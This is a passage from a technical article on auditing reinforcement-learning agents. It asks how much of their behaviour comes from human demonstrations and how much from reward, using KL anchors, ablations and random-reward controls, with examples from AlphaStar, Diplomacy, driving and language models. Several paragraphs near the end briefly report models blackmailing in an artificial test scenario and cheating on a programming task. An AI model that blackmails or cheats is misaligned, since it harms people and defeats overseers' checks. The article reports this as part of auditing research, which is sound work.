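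The difference is reversed for actions that the reference rarely takes. Suppose the couriers took Canal Street only 0.1% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.2, the robot takes it 13% of the time under KL(policy‖reference) and 80% under KL(reference‖policy). If the reference never takes Canal Street, KL(policy‖reference) rules it out completely, while KL(reference‖policy) still allows 80%. An anchor therefore explains a missing action well only if the penalty is KL(policy‖reference).

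A paper's description of the order may be wrong. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paper for one published method describes one order while the method's public code uses the other, and that this makes a notable difference to performance.

An agent can also have an anchor that isn't in any loss function. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program for board games, simulates many lines of play before each move, using a policy network to guide which moves it tries. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that the share of simulations each move receives approximates the KL(reference‖policy) solution, with the network's output as the reference. The coefficient is c√N/(A + N), where N is the number of simulations, A is the number of legal moves and c is a constant that controls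 exploration.

With 30 legal moves and c = 2, the coefficient is 0.18 after 50 simulations and 0.03 after 5,000. If the network learned from human games, the search keeps the program close to human play, but less so as it runs more simulations.

### What the final policy cannot reveal

An auditor who has the reference policy and knows β can rearrange the first formula:

β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) = Q(a) − β log Z.

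For the robot with β = 0.2, the left side is 0.45 for Canal Street and −0.55 for Mill Street. These differ by 1, which equals the difference in value. The auditor could repeat this calculation for thousands of recorded situations and look first at those where the reward changed the policy most.

Without the reference policy, the calculation is impossible, however well the auditor knows the final policy. To prove this, take any other reference π₁ that allows the same actions as π₀, and change the values to

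Q₁(a) = Q(a) + β log(π₀(a)/π₁(a)).

Then π₁(a) exp(Q₁(a)/β) = π₁(a) × exp(Q(a)/β) × π₀(a)/π₁(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β). The new reference and values give exactly the same policy as the old ones.

All three histories in this table produce a robot that takes Canal Street 94% of the time with β = 0.2.

| Reference: Mill Street / Canal Street | Value of Mill Street | Value of Canal Street |
|---|---|---|
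| 90% / 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 6% / 94% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the first history, the reward overturned the couriers' habit. In the last, the couriers already preferred Canal Street and the reward changed nothing.

Testing the robot in more situations would not show which part of its policy comes from the reference and which from the reward. If the engineers change the reference from π₀ to π₁ and add β log(π₀/π₁) to the reward at every step, the total reward minus the penalties stays the same for every policy, so both setups have the same best policy in every situation. A KL penalty with its arguments in the opposite order has the same problem, because for any reference π₁, the action values α − ρπ₁(a)/π(a) reproduce the final policy π.

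If the auditor also knows β and can calculate the true values from the reward code, only one reference fits the policy. In the example, values of 0 and 1 leave only the first row. But few tasks are simple enough to calculate the values exactly, and the calculation would give the wrong reference if training left the policy short of the optimum.

### Imitation inside the reward part

Over many steps, Q(a) depends on what the agent does later, which the anchor also affects. Serra-Gomez and colleagues write the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, minus the KL penalties the agent will incur on the way. An action can therefore have a low value because it leads to situations where the agent must depart from its reference.

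Suppose the reference takes Mill Street and Canal Street equally often, and each street leads to a second corner where the robot must turn right to reach the customer. The couriers turned right 90% of the time after Mill Street, but only 1% of the time after Canal Street. Delivery earns a reward of 1 by either route, and β is 0.2.

At the second corner, a robot that came by Mill Street turns right almost every time, and its expected reward minus its expected penalty is 0.98. A robot that came by Canal Street turns right 60% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.60 and its expected penalty is 0.42, so the difference is 0.18. These differences are the values of the two streets at the first corner, where the robot takes Mill Street 98% of the time.

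The formula attributes this whole preference to the reward, because the reference gives both streets equal probability at the first corner. Yet both streets allow the same reward, and the preference comes only from how the couriers behaved at the second corner.

Some agents, including the driving agents of Cornelisse and colleagues, are trained with the penalty as a separate loss in each situation rather than as part of the reward. Their values then include only reward, but this reward is earned by an agent whose later actions are still anchored. In the example, the values would be 1.00 and 0.60, and the robot would still take Mill Street 88% of the time.

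Splitting the probability of a whole trip avoids this problem. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to complete sequences of steps, making the probability of each sequence proportional to its probability under the reference times exp(total reward/β). Successful deliveries by the two streets earn the same reward, so this version correctly attributes the difference between them to the reference. It is exact only if the agent's actions fully determine what happens. Otherwise, the formula also makes lucky outcomes more likely, which no policy can do.

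Hwang and colleagues use this formula to improve language-model agents without changing the underlying model. They run several copies of an agent on the same task and train a separate network to predict future reward. At intervals, they drop some of the less promising copies and duplicate the better ones. This approximates the anchored optimum, and with enough copies it outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method on shopping, science and crafting tasks. Because the reference model and the reward predictor remain separate, an auditor could turn off the predictor and observe how the reference model behaves without it.

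### Agents that the formula does not describe

The formula describes the best policy, which training may not reach. If the coefficient falls during training, as VPT's did, the policy may lag behind the best policy for the current coefficient. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), for example, anchored a small driving policy to a reference model about 50 times its size. The reference sees the whole traffic scene, while each car sees only what is near it. The reference may therefore give different predictions for two scenes that look identical to the car, and the car's policy has to compromise between them. In either scene alone, the resulting gap between the policy and the reference would look like an effect of the reward.

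When imitation supplies only the initial weights, no formula separates the reference's contribution to the policy from the reward's. The training objective doesn't include the reference, so what remains of the reference depends on the learning rate, the length of training and what the agent happened to try. An auditor can still compute log(π/π₀), but it no longer measures reward. There is no such formula for DQfD's margin loss either, because the loss changes the learned values themselves.

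### Anchoring agents to human play on purpose

Most of the agents in earlier sections used human data to learn faster, but researchers at Meta AI anchored their agents to make them play like humans. They worked largely on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and can hardly win without cooperating. In the version they used, players cannot talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves.

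Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, which searches before each move for a policy that maximises the expected score minus λ × KL(policy‖reference), where the reference is a network cloned from human games. With enough search, its policy takes the form of the first formula, with λ in place of β. They tested how often each agent's top choice matched the orders people gave in 226 games, and how well the agent scored against six copies of the cloned policy.

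| Anchor weight λ | Match with human moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (cloned policy) | High | Low |
| 0.1 | About the same as the cloned policy | 1.4 times the cloned policy's |
| 0.001 | About 6% better than with no anchor | About 5% better than with no anchor |
| 0 (no anchor) | Low | High |

Over part of this range, the agent became stronger without becoming less human-like, and a very weak anchor improved both measures compared with none. However, the agent still used human data when λ was zero. Its search was limited to at most 30 moves, sampled from those that were likely under the cloned policy, and it evaluated positions with a network trained on human games. The comparison therefore measures only the anchor's contribution.

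In chess, Jacob and colleagues combined AlphaZero-style search with networks that imitate players of a given rating. For players rated about 1900, the network alone predicted 53.2% of moves. Moderate influence from the search raised this to 54.3%, but stronger influence lowered it to 52.4%. For players rated about 1100, the best setting improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, so a model that also plans predicts them better.

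A policy's human-like behaviour does not necessarily come from imitation. People pursue rewards too, so the part of the policy that comes from the reward can also make an agent more like them.

Jacob and colleagues also write that they did not find the exact form of the penalty critical, although their chess and Diplomacy agents used opposite orders. This can be consistent with the robot example, because they measured average score and the accuracy of the agent's top choice. Neither measure is sensitive to whether an agent takes an action 4% of the time or almost never, a difference that could matter a great deal in a safety audit.

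*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL from search to training. Its agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, with anchor weights that varied between simulated players. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the participants who played at least five games. They averaged scores of 27% and 26%, compared with an even share of 14%. An agent trained without human data averaged 13% and came 32nd. The standard errors for Diplodocus were about 4 points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

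Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from human data but had no anchor. Its play became less human-like during training. It scored 15% in a pool of other agents, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

Diplodocus is also a real example of imitation inside the reward part. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a λ of only 0.0001. At that weight, an advantage of 0.1 percentage points in expected score multiplies a move's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the reference term has little effect on the choice. But the values came from training games in which the simulated players had much stronger anchors, always in one version of Diplodocus and some of the time in the other. During play, the search also allows for other players staying close to human habits. Much of the human influence on its moves therefore probably comes through Q.

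### Anchored driving agents

Recent driving agents use both orders of the penalty. Chang and colleagues use KL(policy‖reference) and also tried a reward of log π₀(a), which pays the agent for actions that the reference considers likely. This second signal is imitation inside the reward code, like AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards. With weight w, it changes the split to

log π(a) = (1 + w/β) log π₀(a) + Q(a)/β − constant,

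where Q(a) now covers only the task reward. An auditor who overlooked the likelihood reward would underestimate the reference's share.

The likelihood reward is highest when the agent always takes the reference's most likely action, while the KL penalty also rewards variety. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the likelihood reward alone made the cars' behaviour less varied. With the goal reward alone, the cars scored 0.70 on a standard measure of realism. Adding the likelihood reward left that score almost unchanged at 0.69, while adding the KL penalty instead raised it to 0.73.

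They then removed the reward for reaching a destination, leaving only penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. A parked car would do almost perfectly on this reward. With the KL anchor, however, the cars still drove realistically, scoring 0.74. The reference was trained on the driving of people who were going somewhere, so the anchor still pushed the policy to travel, which the reward no longer did.

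Cornelisse and colleagues criticised this system for replaying recorded road users during training, but one of its experiments partly addresses that criticism. To simulate pedestrians and cyclists, Chang and colleagues trained a policy that controlled every road user. Removing the KL penalty reduced realism from 0.73 to 0.61, so the penalty helped even without replayed road users.

Cornelisse and colleagues use the opposite order, KL(reference‖policy), with a constant coefficient of 0.075. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also uses this order because it penalises a policy for dropping actions that are likely under the reference.

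The reward still changed the driving a great deal. In tests among replayed human traffic, a car that followed the policy cloned from 30 minutes of driving reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road only 37% of the time, compared with 97% for the agent anchored to that clone. An agent trained without the anchor did equally well, but its action probabilities moved further from the clone's throughout training. Its at-fault collisions were also more often severe, with 23% changing the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for an anchored agent.

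The order of the penalty may help explain why the anchored cars left the road more often. Suppose the clone makes a certain steering error 10% of the time, and the error turns a completed drive, worth 1, into a crash, worth −1. With a coefficient of 0.075, the best policy under KL(reference‖policy) still makes the error about 0.4% of the time. With the order reversed, it would make the error about 3 times in 10 trillion. A real car can usually correct one bad action, so the true effect is probably smaller than this single-decision calculation suggests. Cornelisse and colleagues could test this by reversing the order, adjusting the coefficient to keep the cars about as human-like overall, and counting how often they leave the road.

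## Retraining without the demonstrations

An auditor can avoid relying on a formula by asking for an ablation, in which engineers retrain the agent several times without one of the imitation routes in the inventory, such as the KL anchor or the initial weights. If delivery robots trained without the couriers' records still slow down at the school, they did not need the records to learn this. If they drive past at full speed, the records contributed the slowing, at least in a robot that also learned from this reward.

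Imitation may have a different effect when there is no reward training. To find out, engineers need a *two-by-two design*, with agents trained on both signals, on imitation only, on reward only and on neither. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, gives the standard formula for how far two components depend on each other:

interaction = both − imitation only − reward only + neither

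If the interaction is zero, the effects of the two signals add up. A positive interaction means that each signal helps more when the other is present, and a negative one means that their effects partly overlap. In the earlier example of the hard-to-find door, the 39 percentage points that required both signals are a positive interaction, assuming that untrained robots deliver nothing.

### AlphaStar with and without human data

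Vinyals and colleagues retrained AlphaStar with different amounts of human data and measured each agent's Elo rating, where a larger lead over an opponent means a higher chance of winning.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reward only, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Initial weights from imitation, then reward | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL anchor | 1,400 |
| The same, with the anchor and strategy statistics | 1,540 |

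In this simplified setup, the agents played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and those trained with rewards learned without exploiters for at most 10 billion steps. At the training speed given for the full system, that would take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full league. The agent without human data might have improved with more time, so these ratings measure what human data contributes to a short run.

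The table omits an agent trained on neither signal. A bot that never acts can stand in for it, and that bot's rating is the zero point of this scale.

| | No reward training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| **No imitation** | 0 (stand-in) | 149 |
| **Imitation** | 936 | 1,020 |

Reward training adds 149 points to an agent trained without demonstrations, but only 84 to one that first learned to imitate human play. Imitation adds 936 points without reward training and 871 with it. The interaction is −65 points, meaning that the two methods together add 65 points less than the sum of their separate gains.

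The contribution of each signal therefore depends on which one the auditor counts first. Imitation gets 936 points and reward training gets 84 if the auditor counts imitation first, but the split is 871 and 149 if reward training is first. The *Shapley value* averages each signal's contribution over all such orders. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper by Shapley, which introduced it as the only fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. Here it gives (936 + 871)/2 = 903.5 points to imitation and (149 + 84)/2 = 116.5 to reward training. Out of the total of 1,020, an auditor could therefore report that AlphaStar's strength is 89% imitation and 11% reward.

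That percentage depends on the rest of the training. With the anchor and statistics in place, the agent reaches 1,540, so reward training adds 604 points to the supervised agent instead of 84. Repeating the Shapley calculation with 1,540 in place of 1,020 raises the reward's share to 24% and changes the interaction from −65 to +455. One plausible reason is that the anchor stops reward training from destroying human skills before it can build on them. The size and direction of the interaction depend on how the engineers combined the two signals, so no single percentage is correct.

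The choice of stand-in for the untrained network also matters, because the interaction without the anchor would be positive if that network were rated above 65. Engineers can usually measure an agent easily before either kind of training. *COLLATOR* (2026) reports this measurement for a language model that organises the work of other models. The system answered 4%, 16% and 46% of questions correctly on three tests, so zero would have been a poor substitute on at least two of them.

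The gains credited to the anchor and the statistics also depend on the order in which they were added. The anchor added 380 rating points and the statistics added 140, but Vinyals and colleagues added the statistics last. Covering every combination of initial weights, anchor and statistics would take eight reward-trained agents, and they report four. Without the others, we can't tell whether the statistics would have added more to an agent that had no anchor.

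The agents trained without human data were still tested against opponents that drew on it. These included the 17 agents with human strategies from AlphaStar's robustness test and 40 early players from the full league. An agent that had learned a sound but unusual style from reward alone would have had no practice against human strategies.

### The same design with a language model

Language-model developers usually call behaviour cloning *supervised fine-tuning*. They train the model to reproduce example responses, often written by another model, and then train it on a reward. *TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) reports results for all four cells of the design. Its agent investigates why an online advertising campaign's results changed. The agent queries a database, then names one of 12 causes and, where necessary, the affected part of the campaign. In some test cases, the correct answer is that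 nothing happened beyond ordinary noise.

| Training | Fully correct | Readable answers | Correct when nothing had happened | Queries and other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.9% | 53% | 41% | 22.1 |
| Reward only | 43.4% | 68% | 28% | 16.0 |
| Imitation only | 63.7% | 100% | 76% | 10.8 |
| Both | 75.7% | 100% | 49% | 11.7 |

The "neither" condition is an existing language model already trained on a great deal of human writing, so the comparison measures only what 1,200 more demonstrations add to what the model had already learned by imitation.

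Reward training raised the share of fully correct answers by 27.5 percentage points without the demonstrations and by 12.0 points with them. This interaction of −15.5 points suggests that the signals overlap. However, imitation reduced the failure rate by 57% with or without reward training, and reward training reduced it by 33% with or without imitation, so in relative terms neither signal affects how well the other works. An auditor who reports an interaction must therefore give the scale, and should be suspicious of one that disappears on another reasonable scale.

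Much of imitation's contribution was teaching the answer format. The reward-only agent often produced answers that the scoring program could not read. Of its readable answers, 64% were correct, the same as for the imitation-only agent. This comparison is rough because the unreadable answers may have come from harder cases. Sun and colleagues rescored the same answers with a stricter program that required the complete prescribed format. The reward-only score fell from 43.4% to 31.7%, while the scores of both agents trained on demonstrations did not change. Changing only the scoring program therefore raised the measured benefit of adding imitation to reward training from 32 to 44 points.

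The other columns show that reward training made the agent worse at recognising that nothing had happened, whether or not it had learned from demonstrations. Reward training also reduced tool use by six calls per case without demonstrations, but increased it by one call per case with them. An auditor who checked only whether answers were correct would miss both effects.

An anchor didn't help the agent recognise these cases. Sun and colleagues repeated the combined training with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation-only agent. The imitation-only agent was right in 76% of the cases, while the combined agent was right in 49% without the penalty and 30% with it. There were only 20 cases, each tried five times, so the drop from 49% to 30% may be due to chance. The penalty's coefficient was also small, at 0.005. Still, an auditor should not assume that an anchor preserved a particular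 habit just because the reference policy had it.

Sun and colleagues also filtered the demonstrations using the hidden labels that they later used to compute the reward. They had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, attempt the cases, and kept only the attempts whose answers matched the labels. Like AlphaStar's training on games that players had won, this filtering puts part of the reward's influence into the imitation-only cell.

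Other systems show the opposite interaction. *MARCO* (2026) describes a language model trained to edit molecules. Reward training had a substantially stronger effect on this model after supervised fine-tuning than without it, perhaps because fine-tuning taught it edits it would seldom have found by exploring. *IndusAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that inspects industrial products for defects, warns that its own test without supervised fine-tuning applies only to its training setup, and the same caution applies to all these results.

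### When the reward already covers what the demonstrations teach

Engineers can also train with and without imitation under each of two rewards, to see whether demonstrations supply something that one reward omits. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) did this with simulated players of the table-top game Klask. Each player moves a peg with magnets under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. A round also ends if a player's peg falls into their own goal.

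Some agents started from random weights and others from a cloned policy. The sparse reward gave 10 for scoring and −10 for conceding. The dense reward added several terms, including −10 for letting one's own peg fall into the goal and small bonuses for hitting the ball and moving it forward. Each of the four combinations of starting point and reward had five agents, and each agent played 1,000 test rounds against the same fixed opponent.

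With the sparse reward, starting from the cloned policy reduced the share of rounds that ended with the agent's own peg in its goal from 34% to 13%. With the dense reward, the share was 5% without the cloned policy and 7% with it, a difference well within the noise. The demonstrations seem to have helped the agent avoid this mistake only with the sparse reward, which, unlike the dense reward, doesn't penalise it directly.

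The sparse reward may even have encouraged the mistake, because dropping the peg into the goal ends the round and so protects a weak player from conceding and losing 10. Two of the five agents that started from random weights did it in about half their rounds. Sohm and colleagues attribute this to agents wandering into the goal early in training, but nobody has tested whether they learned to do it deliberately. Engineers could test this by adding only the −10 penalty to the sparse reward and repeating the comparison.

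### How the comparison can mislead

The Klask results also show why one training run per cell is not enough. Apart from the two that failed badly, the agents that started from random weights dropped their pegs into the goal in about 22% of rounds. Engineers who trained only one agent from random weights would have had a two-in-five chance of getting a bad one and greatly overestimating the benefit of imitation. Even with five agents per cell, the only statistically clear difference was that rounds lasted longer, by 38 steps on average (95% confidence interval 2 to 75).

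An early comparison with a single run suggested that the cloned policy made agents worse under the dense reward. This apparent harm disappeared when Sohm and colleagues trained more agents and tested them against a different opponent, but we can't tell which change removed it.

Too few runs can hide a real contribution as easily as they can create a false one. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) removed five components, one at a time, from a system that uses language models to invent learning algorithms. It compared eight pairs of results for each component, with each result based on three runs, and found no statistically significant effect. The paper notes that this design had little power to detect effects of the size it observed. An auditor should treat such a result as uninformative, not as evidence that the component contributed nothing.

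A second problem is the choice of settings. If engineers retune the agent after removing the demonstrations, they change two things at once, as OpenAI did when it changed the learning rate for VPT's run without an anchor. But keeping the settings fixed can also be unfair, because engineers usually choose them to suit the full agent. Sun and colleagues used the same reward-training settings from both starting points, so their comparison isolates the effect of the starting point, but other settings might have helped the reward-only agent more. The best remedy is to run the comparison twice, once with the original settings and once with settings tuned separately for each agent. If the demonstrations make a similar difference both times, the tuning is probably not responsible.

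Engineers also have to decide what counts as equal training, because an agent that learns from demonstrations first gets extra updates as well as extra information. The plan in *CONCORD-Rec* gives all eight main variants the same total training. Removing the reward raises a similar problem because an agent that skips reward training also skips thousands of updates, and those updates can change a policy even when the reward is random.

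Most published tests measure only a score, as Hester and colleagues did when they removed DQfD's losses one at a time. Two agents with the same score can play very differently, so an auditor should choose behaviours in advance and measure each one in every cell. For AlphaStar, these might include ineffective clicks, aiming outside the camera view and the range of units it builds, none of which can be inferred from Elo ratings.

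Measuring behaviour would not help show what the demonstrations add if the agent trained without them can barely play. Without human data, AlphaStar is rated 149, well below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" opponent. If such an agent never aimed outside the camera view, we would learn almost nothing about why the final agent doesn't, because the weaker agent may not aim at anything sensible. Comparing agents rated 1,020 and 1,400, which differ only in the anchor, would be more useful. Engineers could also swap the demonstrators instead of removing them, as in the example of the two streets, so that both agents would be competent.

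The last obstacle is the amount of computing required. AlphaStar's full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. Running it five times with human data and five times without would take ten times as much computing. Vinyals and colleagues scaled the experiment down, but a smaller agent may keep different habits. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of language model on the same mixture of worked mathematics problems, then rewarded them for correct answers. The smaller model came to answer in computer code, while the larger one shifted towards ordinary language.

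Engineers might also save money by comparing agents after supervised fine-tuning and skipping reinforcement learning. This can miss effects that appear only later, as OpenAI found when it chose VPT's early-game videos. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), language-model agents fine-tuned in different ways performed similarly at first but diverged after identical reinforcement learning. With up to 16 attempts per task, an agent that had also learned to predict the outcomes of its actions solved 24 of 89 tasks, slightly more than the 21 solved by one that had learned only the actions.

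### Using part of the design

When engineers can't run all four cells, two can be informative. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two Gemini models that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with the production versions, which had further training, including reinforcement learning. The researchers measured refusals, cheating on a programming task, choices in ethical dilemmas and other behaviours. To their surprise, the models were very similar on most of these behaviours, which suggests that the later training contributed little to them. The researchers limit this conclusion to Gemini.

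Reward training might still have been able to change those behaviours. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning largely set the values that language models expressed, and that later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers barely changed them. In widely used datasets, the two answers in a pair differ little in the values they express. When the researchers built pairs whose values differed sharply, the same kind of training could override what the models had learned from supervised fine-tuning.

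Supervised fine-tuning can pass on a habit that an older model learned through reinforcement learning, if the older model wrote the example responses. The two-by-two design would correctly attribute the new model's habit to the demonstrations, but an auditor looking for its original cause would have to examine the older model's training.

### Removing or replacing one kind of demonstration

Often the auditor suspects one kind of demonstration, such as couriers' trips past the school. Deleting those trips and retraining can give the wrong answer, though it seems the natural test. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes an experiment on two unwanted behaviours of a Gemini model: denying that the year was 2026, and using blackmail in an artificial test scenario.

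The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 prompts with responses from another Gemini model, and both confusion about dates and blackmail appeared. They then replaced Gemini's responses with ones from other models for the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. The confusion about dates largely disappeared, but it remained when they deleted those prompts instead. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

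Google DeepMind suggests that related behaviour in the remaining examples makes up for the deleted ones. Deleting the couriers' trips past the school could fail to remove the habit for the same reason, because the robot might still learn to slow down from trips past playgrounds. Replacing the trips with recordings of couriers who drive past the school at normal speed gives the robot direct evidence of a different habit. Deletion shows whether the robot needs the original trips to learn the habit, while replacement shows whether changing them is enough to remove it.

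In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on demonstrations containing different reasoning habits. They then gave each copy the same reward training on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With reward training alone, the model reached about 30% accuracy. Demonstrations of habits such as checking results and abandoning failed approaches raised its accuracy to about that of a stronger model, Qwen-2.5-3B, which reached about 60%, also without demonstrations.

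Two controls show that the model benefited from the way of working demonstrated in the examples rather than from their solutions. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Examples with blank reasoning, including some padded to the same length, left accuracy at 30–35%, so extra text alone did not help.

Whether a habit survived reward training also depended on which other habits the demonstrations contained. When they contained all four habits, reward training strengthened checking and backtracking but suppressed working backwards from the target and setting subgoals. Each suppressed habit persisted when Gandhi and colleagues paired it with backtracking alone. An auditor who tested one habit in isolation could therefore wrongly predict what would happen to it in the full set of demonstrations.

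### Planting a marker habit

Engineers can also add a harmless habit to the demonstrations and see whether it survives reward training. They might edit the couriers' records so that the robot's lights flash twice before every turn at a corner with a postbox. No robot would learn this from a reward for delivering parcels, so the auditor knows it came from the demonstrations. Corners without a postbox serve as a comparison. Engineers should measure the habit after imitation and again after reward training, because reward training can't have erased a habit that the cloned policy never learned.

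A marker taught in one situation can easily fail to appear in others. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a language model to put a box around its final answers to mathematics questions, but it boxed only 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training response also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, that share rose to 95%. Adding an unrelated sentence instead, saying that the question was one of a larger set, raised it to 63%, which they cannot explain. Engineers therefore need to test a marker in the situations where they intend to look for it.

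Training data sometimes already contains markers. The worked problems that Zhao and colleagues used came from three datasets with recognisable formats, two in different styles of code and one in ordinary language. Their reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the format. The smaller model used a mixture of formats before reward training, but switched almost entirely to one during the first pass through the training questions. With a KL coefficient ten times as large, it kept giving some answers in ordinary language and was about as accurate, so the stronger KL penalty preserved a format that the model did not need.

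The surviving format was not always the most common or the most accurate. In one mixture, the model initially wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, but ended up using the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of data in the first format, the initial proportions were similar, but the model ended up using the first, even though the second was more accurate at the start. The model's final accuracy was also lower.

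Reward training can strengthen a habit that does not affect the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on a single code format, in which it marked explanatory notes with either single or double quotation marks. During reward training, it settled on one style, although the choice could not affect the answer. Perhaps that style happened to be more common in correct answers. If a marker becomes more frequent after reward training, an auditor should not conclude that the reward favours it or that imitation has a stronger influence.

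A marker that doesn't reduce the reward is also weak evidence about whether a habit that does reduce it would survive. Engineers could plant several markers that reduce the reward by different amounts, including zero. Suppose the reference policy shows each marker half the time and the anchor is 0.1 × KL(policy‖reference). For a single decision, the best anchored policy would still show a marker 50% of the time if it had no effect on the reward, 38% if it reduced the reward by 0.05, and 12% if it reduced the reward by 0.2. If the markers appear much less often than this, the anchor is not constraining the agent as the engineers intended.

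Whether a marker survives also depends on how engineers taught it. De la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of a model trained to follow a written philosophy. This training greatly reduced the model's misconduct in test scenarios. One version was trained only on example responses, while the other was first trained on documents about the philosophy. Further training on unrelated examples erased up to 88% of the improvement in the first version and 39% in the second. They ran this comparison once, and the further training was also imitation, not reinforcement learning. But the result suggests that a marker planted in a few recordings may be more fragile than a habit that runs through all of them, so losing the marker doesn't prove that reward training erased the couriers' other habits.

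## Retraining with a meaningless reward

To test what the reward contributed, engineers can keep the cloned policy and the training procedure but replace the reward with one unrelated to the task. Comparing against an imitation-only agent, as in a two-by-two design, takes less compute, but that agent gets neither the reward nor the updates made during reward training. An agent trained on a meaningless reward still goes through those updates, so any improvement it makes can't be due to what the real reward measures.

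### Noise, constants and flipped rewards

Suppose a delivery robot trained by behavioural cloning delivers 60% of its parcels, and reward training raises this to 90%. The engineers then repeat the reward training from the same cloned robot, but toss a coin after each trip to decide whether it earns 1 or 0. If the new robot delivers 80%, 20 of the 30 percentage points gained did not require a reward that distinguishes deliveries from failures.

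Engineers could also use a constant reward, but this can still affect what the robot learns. For example, a robot that earns 1 for every step until it delivers the parcel will learn to take as long as possible. With other training methods, a constant reward prevents any learning, so the test is the same as not training.

A third option is to flip the reward, so that failures receive the reward that successes used to receive. A flipped reward still contains information about the task, which the agent could use to learn to fail. Flipping the reward therefore tests whether its direction matters, while a noise reward tests whether the agent needs any information from the reward.

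### The language model that learned from coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed why this control is necessary. The researchers studied language models, which first learn to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the demonstrated action. Reward training then starts from the resulting weights, as AlphaStar's reward training started from a policy cloned from human games.

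Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. It initially solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test. They trained it for 300 steps with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those with above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. They then repeated the training with other rewards.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
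|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The same, using only questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The third reward is given only for one particular wrong answer, not for every wrong answer, so it is not a true flip. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, so the reward still encouraged mostly sound reasoning.

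Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points when the coin was biased, giving each answer a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward. When the chance was zero, no answer scored above or below its group's average, so GRPO did not change the model.

Unlike Qwen models, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained with random rewards, although some improved with correct ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated this difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model. Many researchers had been testing new rewards mainly on Qwen models, where a large gain might not have come from the proposed reward.

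Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to a behaviour learned in pretraining. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers containing code above 90%. To test whether the code helped, they made the model without this training begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. Its accuracy rose by 15.0 percentage points, while that of a Llama model fell by 21.6.

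### Why noise could help

Researchers still disagree about how random rewards strengthen a useful habit. Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. The 2026 revision of their paper gives this explanation more prominence. With a typical limit of 20%, updates stop raising a word's probability at 1.2 times its old value and stop lowering it at 0.8 times. For a word with a probability of 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, so the rule does not restrict increases, but it stops decreases at 72%. If random rewards push the word up and down equally often, the net effect is upwards, and likely words become more likely.

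When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the same model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words or word fragments in training, and they calculate that the raw update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

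That ratio doesn't settle the matter, because under random rewards the raw updates have no consistent direction, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. If the corrections all pointed the same way, their total could match it after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

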